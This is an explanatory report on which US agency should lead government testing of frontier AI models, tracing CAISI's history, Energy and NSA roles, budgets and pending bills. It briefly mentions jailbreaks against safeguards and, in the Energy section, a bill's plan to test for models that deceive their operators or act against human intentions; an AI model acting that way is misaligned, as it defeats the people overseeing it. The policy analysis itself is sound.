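# Think-tank positions on which US agency should lead frontier AI testing

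## Who tests frontier AI for the US government, and what would it mean to lead?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since late 2023, the US Commerce Department has had a small office that tests how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

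Two other parts of the government have a strong claim to the work. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, some of which work on nuclear weapons and run classified supercomputers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, is part of the Defense Department, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025. Policy groups have argued since 2024 over which of these should be the lead agency. The lead agency would hold the agreements with AI developers and coordinate the tests, even if other agencies ran some of them. No statute settles the question, and every arrangement so far has rested on executive decisions, which officials have changed several times.

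### What happens in a test

If a company keeps its model on its own servers, testers need the company to give them access. Testing a model before its release is called pre-deployment testing. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, so the government can test it without anyone's permission.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of the open-weight case. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the center finished its 21-page assessment on July 8. The testers compared the model's results on sets of tasks with those of American models. It did about as well as GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and about as well as Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks. The comparison uses a common scale on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an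 even chance of solving a task would rise to about ten chances in eleven.

The testers also looked at safeguards, meaning whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether a user can talk it out of refusing. CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. That resistance matters less for an open-weight model, because people who run one on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

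Much of the work of testing is writing questions that a model has not already seen in training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such set, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the center. Experts curated its 600 chemistry questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The set is meant to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what its user already knows. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Even when the models recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose, they usually answered it.

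To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is classified. Tests like this require staff with security clearances, secure computers, and often a way to move a company's model onto those computers without leaking it.

### Five things an agency might lead

"Leading" frontier AI testing can mean at least five different jobs, and an agency can hold one of them without the others.

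- Holding access agreements with developers. Testing is voluntary, so somebody has to negotiate the terms and be the office that a company calls.
- Designing tests. This takes people who understand both AI models and the weapon or attack in question, though, as DualChem shows, a contractor can do a good part of it.
- Running classified tests, for which the Energy Department and the NSA already have the facilities.
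- Advising on or deciding what follows. A bad result might lead to a quiet recommendation to the developer or to an order that takes the model off the market.
- Publishing results, so that outside researchers can check the methods and companies can choose among models with some knowledge of the risks.

An agency can test frontier models without having much say in what the government does about them. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center seems to have tested the models only days before they went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what they could do. But the decision came out of a struggle among cabinet secretaries, presidential aides and business leaders. The test results appear to have counted for little, even though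 the testers worked in the department that formally made the decision.

### The division of labor from 2023 to 2025

The AI Safety Institute was announced in November 2023, just after President Biden's executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements would give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not require anyone to publish the test results, and they did not cover other frontier developers.

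The fullest official answer to the question of who should do what came two months later, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25. In it Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing, and split the tests themselves by subject and by secrecy:

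| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Commerce (AISI) | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Commerce (AISI) | No single lead; Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to write a roadmap, Energy to set up a pilot project |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy | Energy, mainly through its nuclear weapons agency |
| Models acting autonomously in harmful ways | Commerce (AISI) | Not assigned |

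Biden gave the NSA 120 days to build up its classified testing and told the Energy Department to seek to do the same in that time. He gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. Energy was to complete its first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, testing it as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more dangerous.

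Every agency that tested a model had to send its results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified material. If any agency found a serious danger, the institute would tell the developer and recommend a remedy. Commerce therefore led in that it managed the relationships with developers and collected the findings, while other agencies were responsible for much of the most sensitive testing. Biden gave Commerce no role in evaluating models for national security uses, which was left to the agencies that wanted to use them.

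The U.S. AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 and took the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop test methods together, lend each other experts and equipment, and assess risks jointly. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

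On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NSM-25 had remained in force for more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office in January 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) characterizes the change as one from cautious governance to fast adoption, and the new memorandum is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. It also gave the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. But Trump did not address it to the Commerce Secretary, and no clause in it replaces the old division of labor for testing commercial models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued three days before the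 memorandum, filled part of that gap for cyber capabilities by giving the NSA a central role.

### The center under its second name

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, removing "safety" from its name, and it continued testing. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the following month, gave the center further tasks, including studying Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publishing the findings "as appropriate". Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quoted this part of the plan in a letter to Lutnick. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan as also asking NIST, including the center, to work with industry on bringing AI into standards for incident response.

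In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Action Plan and Lutnick's directives. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the new agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms, which gave the center access to five of the main American developers. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without giving a reason, Transformer noted.

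With NSM-25 gone, the center is the industry's main contact in government largely because Lutnick designated it as such. A commerce secretary can withdraw that designation without involving Congress, and more easily than a president can rewrite a security memorandum.

### Leadership, publication and money in 2026

The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. In July, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the center's acting head. Raman still held both posts in early November.

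The fate of the center's publications is less clear than some accounts suggest. In June 2026 administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume. He argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that open findings help the whole field of AI evaluation and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In November an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), stated without qualification that the center had stopped publishing its research.

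The public record fits a partial halt in publication better than a complete one. NIST released the summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, after the reported order, and that same month the center and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, published a joint test of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, and the record shows nothing recent on the American models that the access agreements cover. In early December NIST was also listing newer documents from the center, including a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 2027, but these are about method, and the list shows no model assessment later than the Kimi K3 test. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint in August that the center had reportedly stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship, which the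 Action Plan had specifically asked it to study.

The center also has much less money than the UK institute, although published ratios differ. In November, the Associated Press put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer had reported in July that the UK institute had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer put the center's funds for the year at about $15 million because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. If it used that figure for its ratio, the two accounts roughly agree and imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

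The center formally remains part of NIST, but its senior staff have been moving toward the White House. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists among the center's functions making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information on October 12, described a plan for three senior officials to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

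In November, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that political appointees might soften or bury findings the technology industry dislikes. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

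## Why do many think tanks want the Commerce center to lead?

The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, made the clearest early case for the Commerce center. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, the institute called AISI the "natural home" for a team that would judge what new models mean for national security. It argued that AISI had already hired strong technical staff, and that NIST has flexible hiring powers and pays well by government standards. It also argued that companies trust NIST and that NIST specializes in measurement.

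Much of this case depends on how few people outside the leading AI companies know how to evaluate a frontier model. The institute thought this shortage left existing government offices poorly equipped for the work. If so, an agency that already employs people with this skill has a head start. But the advantage lasts only as long as they stay, and the center lost two directors between April and July 2026.

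The point about pay holds only in comparison with other agencies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that the best-paid post under NIST's AI evaluation budget for fiscal 2025 paid $164,000. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus equity, for a job on its evaluation team.

The evidence that industry trusts the center is stronger. Egan and colleagues cite accounts published in September 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic described how the center and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. This trust matters a great deal because the center cannot compel anyone to cooperate.

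Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) gives an example of NIST's measurement work. Since 2017, NIST has tested facial recognition programs that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. This is a decent precedent for voluntary testing, but it is less helpful for testing nuclear weapons risks, because NIST mostly lacks the classified knowledge that those tests require.

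### A standards agency with a security job

The Institute for Progress was concerned that national security is not NIST's mission. Without a strong signal from the White House, it expected the center to drift toward writing guidelines like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

As a remedy, the paper proposed that the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, order the center to assess what American and foreign models can do. The center would use unreleased model weights and other private information. It would report to national security officials regularly and whenever they asked, and advise on policy, including the technical parameters that the government uses in export controls.

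The institute did not compare how well the center, the Energy Department and the NSA would do the job. It came closer in August 2026, when *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a division of labor for a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces new AI systems. The paper called for Commerce to lead on frontier AI and for future executive orders to make its primacy clear. Two months earlier, Executive Order 14409 had given the NSA a central role in cyber testing.

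Under their plan, CAISI would be the government's hub for AI expertise and evaluation. It would supply tests and analysis to the agencies that manage particular dangers, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biology and the Treasury for finance. The NSA would help AI companies with security, harden networks and products, and build systems for tracking AI-driven attacks across companies. It would also give CAISI data on how much AI helps the NSA's own code-breaking, so that CAISI could see how models perform in real operations.

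Fist and colleagues also favored Commerce because, besides NIST, it houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls on AI, and the CHIPS Program Office, which they credit with the government's best semiconductor expertise. They asked for a budget of at least $84 million a year but thought autonomy mattered more than size. They wanted the center to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, place its own staff inside AI companies, and sign contracts with those companies to support security work. They argued for Commerce more than they compared candidates, but they did specify what the other agencies would do.

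### What a much larger center would need

The most detailed plan for an expanded center is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group. It calls the expanded center CAISI+. A fellow wrote the memo during a six-month, part-time program for people developing policy ideas, so it is best read as one person's plan.

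CAISI+ would test models for dangerous capabilities and for behavior such as deception, fund research on keeping AI systems under control, and assess emergencies. Congress would make the CAISI+ director the Principal Advisor on AI Risks to the President and the National Security Council (NSC). Unlike the heads of most offices this size, the director could put threat assessments into the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of the NSC's senior committees.

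The memo's most distinctive material covers the computers needed for testing. Some tests require a model's full weights, so the testers have to host the model themselves and protect it from theft. The memo cites an estimate that this would take 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model.

Security is the harder part. The memo calls for a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to "Security Level 5", a standard from the research organization RAND's playbook on protecting model weights. It cites researchers at the consulting firm Gladstone AI, who think that neither existing data centers nor AI companies are secure enough to stop theft by a hostile state. Reaching that level would therefore take new research as well as construction. If the facility were late or proved infeasible, the center could not host model weights without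 an unacceptable risk of theft.

In the meantime, CAISI+ would seek access to classified computing at the Energy Department's laboratories during the first six months. Later, it would still run less sensitive tests on Energy's machines. Even this ambitious plan for Commerce therefore relies on Energy from the start, but the memo does not address why Energy should not lead. A defender of the plan could answer that computers are easier to lend than a team of evaluators, though this depends on Energy being willing to lend its computers quickly in a crisis.

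All this would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The center's current appropriation is $10 million a year, so the running cost would be 6.7 to 15.5 times that amount.

Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would have Commerce sponsor a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run body that does long-term research for a government sponsor. The proposal is based on the view that a government office cannot hire enough of the right people whatever its budget. FFRDCs can pay more than the civil service. According to the proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. This view of government hiring is hard to reconcile with the Institute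 for Progress's claim that hiring is one of NIST's strengths.

The laboratory could start with dozens of staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute, a defense FFRDC with about 700 staff and $130 million a year, as an example of the scale of the full version. CAISI would oversee the work. Federal rules require a sponsor to have enough in-house expertise to judge an FFRDC, so the laboratory would add to the center's workload as well as its capacity.

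Those rules also require Commerce to show that no existing body can do the job, and the proposal reviews several. The Software Engineering Institute works on defense needs. Energy's Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories mainly use AI to speed up scientific discovery. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which the nonprofit MITRE runs for NIST, concentrates on security and does not evaluate models in general. The proposal compares these institutions only as candidates to do research for Commerce and assumes Commerce's own role.

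Egan and colleagues were more hopeful about the MITRE center and suggested recruiting technical talent through it. That would be quicker than creating a new FFRDC, since these have taken about 18 months to set up after their first announcement. They also said outside experts should not replace government staff, because so much of the work involves classified information.

### Support for the center without a contest

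In a CNAS report, Egan and two colleagues asked the administration to make CAISI the interagency lead for AI risks. They listed AI work at several other agencies, including Energy and the Department of War, and argued that all of it needs deep technical knowledge that one hub could supply. CAISI would "complement, rather than replace" the specialists at those agencies. They explained why a hub would be useful but did not examine whether another agency could be a better one. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the view is theirs.

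Their unusually detailed budget comes to $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The staff would include ten cyber experts, ten biology experts and 20 general evaluators and AI scientists. Staff costs are based on a salary of $190,000 plus 80% for benefits and overhead. The budget excludes a high-security facility like the one in the CAISI+ memo, which explains some of the difference in cost.

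They also expect voluntary arrangements to weaken as developers come to have more to lose from sharing information, and they want the White House's science office to prepare a plan for mandatory testing. If testing became mandatory, the choice of lead agency would depend less on industry trust and more on legal powers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group known as ARI, asked the administration to give AISI a national security role and to send its findings to the NSC and the White House science office. It wanted the NSA, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help AI companies protect themselves from spies. A separate memo, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto), urged Congress to grant NIST's request for $47.7 million in extra AI funding for fiscal 2025, citing NIST's impartiality and its relationships with industry. When AISI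 became CAISI, ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the continuity and asked lawmakers for "sufficient resources and authority" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). None of these documents compares the center with a rival agency.

By May 2026, ARI's position had become more conditional, treating the center as the best option available and possibly a temporary one. In a letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended that CAISI have at least a technical advisory role until Congress could create a dedicated agency. Carson asked the administration to consider what the national laboratories might contribute, particularly on cybersecurity, where many of them already have the staff and do the research. He also wanted a permanent enforcement office in Commerce that could impose civil penalties.

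The Brookings commentary asked Congress to authorize the institute permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. It did not discuss placing the work elsewhere. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended in the summary of its advice for the Action Plan that the government "empower federal bodies" to advance the science of evaluation. The summary does not name one to lead, so CSET's advice does not make it a declared supporter of the Commerce center.

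The agreement among these groups is therefore weaker evidence for the Commerce center than it looks. Most of them were defending or trying to enlarge an existing office that the new administration might have closed. That is sensible, but it is different from choosing the best agency.

### The Mythos and Fable decisions

These groups wanted the center to advise on decisions like the mid-2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but its tests seem to have had little effect on that decision. Transformer reported that the center was also only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

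The officials who discussed the response to Mythos included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau. Chris Fall, the center's director at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. But Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access to the models.

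This episode counts against the argument that the center benefits from sharing a department with the export-control bureau. Fist and colleagues published their version of that argument after the episode. Their request for a direct line to a senior official seems to be the more important part of their plan.

CAISI's technical record in these cases is also more limited than its reputation suggests. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute found and none from CAISI. The UK institute has far more money and staff, so the difference may reflect resources more than skill. CAISI may also have given the companies findings that they did not publish.

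None of this shows that Energy or the NSA would have done better. The officials who fought over the decision were not legally required to act on any agency's test results. Another testing agency would have faced the same dispute, with a different cabinet secretary supporting it.

### Would a law and more money be enough?

Supporters can reply that officials could ignore the center because it is small and no law establishes it. Lawmakers have proposed two main remedies, both led by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

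The larger proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. FedScoop reported that it would codify the center and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. According to Transformer, one section would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license the independent organizations that audit AI developers. This would give the center legal power over developers, who would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

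The smaller is the AI Security and Innovation Act, whose committee text is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Set against what the think tanks requested, the sum is small:

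| Proposal | Amount per year | Multiple of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 2 |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | 5.9 |
| CAISI+ memo | $67–155 million | 6.7–15.5 |
| Fist and colleagues | At least $84 million | 8.4 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | 10 |

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Committee chairman Brian Babin also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Transformer's sources blamed the low figure on a procedural rule that keeps bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by House appropriators, then $20 million.

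The bill would address some of the complaints about influence. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the NSC. The center could run classified tests under voluntary agreements, and the director could decide whether to publish evaluations. The center could also hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, while the CNAS budget includes 55 subject experts and AI scientists.

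However, it would leave the main weakness in place, because the text gives the director no regulatory or enforcement authority. It also bars governments from using what companies share with the center to regulate them. That bar may encourage companies to cooperate, but officials could still disregard the center's findings, as they seem to have done with Mythos. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the text doesn't protect the director from removal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this funding the center could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more." A statute would make the center harder to abolish, at least until the law expired five years after enactment.

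The bill also leaves open where the center should sit. It allows but doesn't require the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the center out of NIST, and the study would cover only other places within Commerce. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

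Neither bill has become law. The Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25, a week after its introduction. That vote is the last action recorded in the American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026). The Great American AI Act has stalled as a package, largely because it would also override many state AI laws. The override would last three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Its sponsors are now trying to pass the bill in pieces. In July they introduced one of these, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential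 summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

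## What is the case for giving the lead to Energy or to defense agencies?

Both of Obernolte's bills would keep the testing center in the Commerce Department. Other lawmakers have proposed giving the work to Energy, and since June 2026 the NSA has been responsible for part of it under Executive Order 14409. The reasoning in both cases is that the agency already has what classified tests require.

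### What a nuclear test requires

To test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, testers need to ask about the hardest steps of the design. Much of that material is classified, so only people with the right clearances may write the questions or read the answers. The model also has to run on computers approved for classified work, and the company has to allow a copy of its weights onto them. Judging the answers reliably takes weapons scientists, who can tell when a confident answer is wrong or a vague one contains the detail that a weapons program lacks.

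The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since April 2024 to test whether its models will share sensitive nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts tried to draw dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings, so outsiders can't tell how much help the models gave. The work began four months before Anthropic signed its agreement with AISI, which suggests Energy can arrange access with a developer on its own.

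The partnership later produced a safeguard, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations, and wrote hundreds of artificial prompts to test it. The NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all queries correctly.

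By those figures, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were weapons queries. Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, so the test is a poor measure of how many false alarms the classifier would raise. In use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second system cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

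Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the safeguard security theater. Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier has little to protect. This seems a better objection to the classifier than to the testing, because a model might still assemble useful help from public material, and cleared experts are the people who can check whether it does.

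The example is good evidence that Energy should test AI models for nuclear risks, a job Biden's 2024 memorandum already gave it, but much weaker evidence that it should lead testing for cyberattack or biological risks.

### Proposals for a larger Energy role

In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski made a broader case for the department in their *Department of Energy AI Act*. The bill's findings cite the national laboratories' more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the classified computing that supports the nuclear stockpile. The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. That is 240 times the Commerce center's current appropriation, but it would have covered a whole AI program, including datasets, computers, new models and at least eight research centers.

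Within that program, Energy would have evaluated AI risks in consultation with Commerce, Homeland Security, the Defense Department, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. The risks included AI help with malware or with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and models that deceive their operators or act against human intentions. But the risk program had to fit Energy's missions, and it did not require developers to hand over their models. The bill did not become law.

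Two months later, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a report on the department's AI work, *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024). Das noted that ten of the department's computers had ranked as the world's most powerful since 1987, and described the department as having one of the government's largest groups of AI experts. Das recommended that it help other agencies and work on making AI secure. The report does not propose that Energy lead frontier model testing, and much of it is about science and energy efficiency.

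Commerce would struggle to reproduce Energy's classified computing and the cleared staff around it. The size of Energy's computers is probably not its main advantage, since the CAISI+ memo's estimate of the chips needed for testing was modest. Most of the national laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), so Energy could offer higher pay without creating a new institution.

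Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would make testing mandatory and put Energy in charge of it. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the department could change that definition only with Congress's approval. Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program.

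Developers would have to take part and, if asked, provide the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce, including as an open-source release, without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Energy would offer classified tests, including attacks on a model's safeguards by teams as skilled as a serious adversary, and give each developer a formal report.

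The ban applies only to developers that don't take part or don't hand over what Energy requests, so a company whose model did badly in testing could still release it. The ban also wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The bill authorizes no money for the program.

Energy might also lead only temporarily. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, possibly including a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

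The sponsors don't explain in their public remarks why they chose Energy. In Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, Hawley called for "common-sense testing" and Blumenthal wanted "a federal entity" to watch for threats. They may have chosen the department because it already has secure facilities, which would suit the bill's 90-day deadline and classified tests.

ARI welcomed the bill, but its statement describes Energy's duties without arguing that Energy is the right agency to perform them. In MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Brad Carson praised bipartisan support for "rules of the road" and called for serious federal oversight. The lack of an endorsement for Energy is consistent with ARI's May 2026 letter to Trump, which asked for a dedicated agency in the long run.

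There were discussions in the House in 2026 about moving the Commerce center to Energy, War or State. According to Transformer, Energy's attractions were its national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while War offered knowledge of military uses and State offered experience in diplomacy. The talks were preliminary, and Transformer did not expect the center to move soon.

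### Energy's own weaknesses

Holding model weights at Energy's laboratories would create a security risk. One speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing in early 2025 called the laboratories "a prime target for espionage" and described years of Chinese efforts to infiltrate them. Unreleased American models would give spies another reason to try. Any agency that held the weights would face some version of this problem, but Energy's facilities also have many outside users. Das counted nearly 40,000 in fiscal 2023. The classified systems are separate from most of that activity, so the risk would depend heavily on where Energy put the models.

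Energy also has a stake in AI's success. The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* brings the national laboratories together with American companies to build an AI platform for science. Energy would therefore be testing companies it also needs as partners. Moving the center to Energy would not remove the conflict between growth and safety that some lawmakers see at Commerce.

### What Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA

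A larger defense role was under discussion by May 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was working on a framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. Trump rejected an early version of the executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reported that the rejected version proposed 90 days of early access and that the final order cut this to 30.

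Section 3 of the order, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the work to three departments:

- the Treasury;
- the Department of War, acting through the NSA's director;
- Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

They must consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director. Trump gave them 60 days, until August 1, to produce a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for access.

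The classified process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War. NIST has a consulting role in designing the system, but the order does not name it among those the director must consult about a particular model.

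Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it can help choose. These are outside organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early so they can strengthen their defenses. They may get it well before the public release. Trump also ruled out using this section to create a mandatory license or approval process.

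Even this order gives the NSA only part of the lead role. In its July analysis, the Congressional Research Service listed the NSA as lead agency for the classified benchmark and the Treasury for the disclosure framework. It also observed that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organizations should do some of the technical work. The Commerce center's own access agreements continue alongside the new arrangement.

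### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the framework on time but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order required only the benchmark and the threshold to be classified. Most of what is publicly known about the rest of the framework comes from people who attended briefings.

According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, a submitted model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company would limit its own employees' access. Various officials would take part in the review instead of a single office, so the framework doesn't settle which agency should lead.

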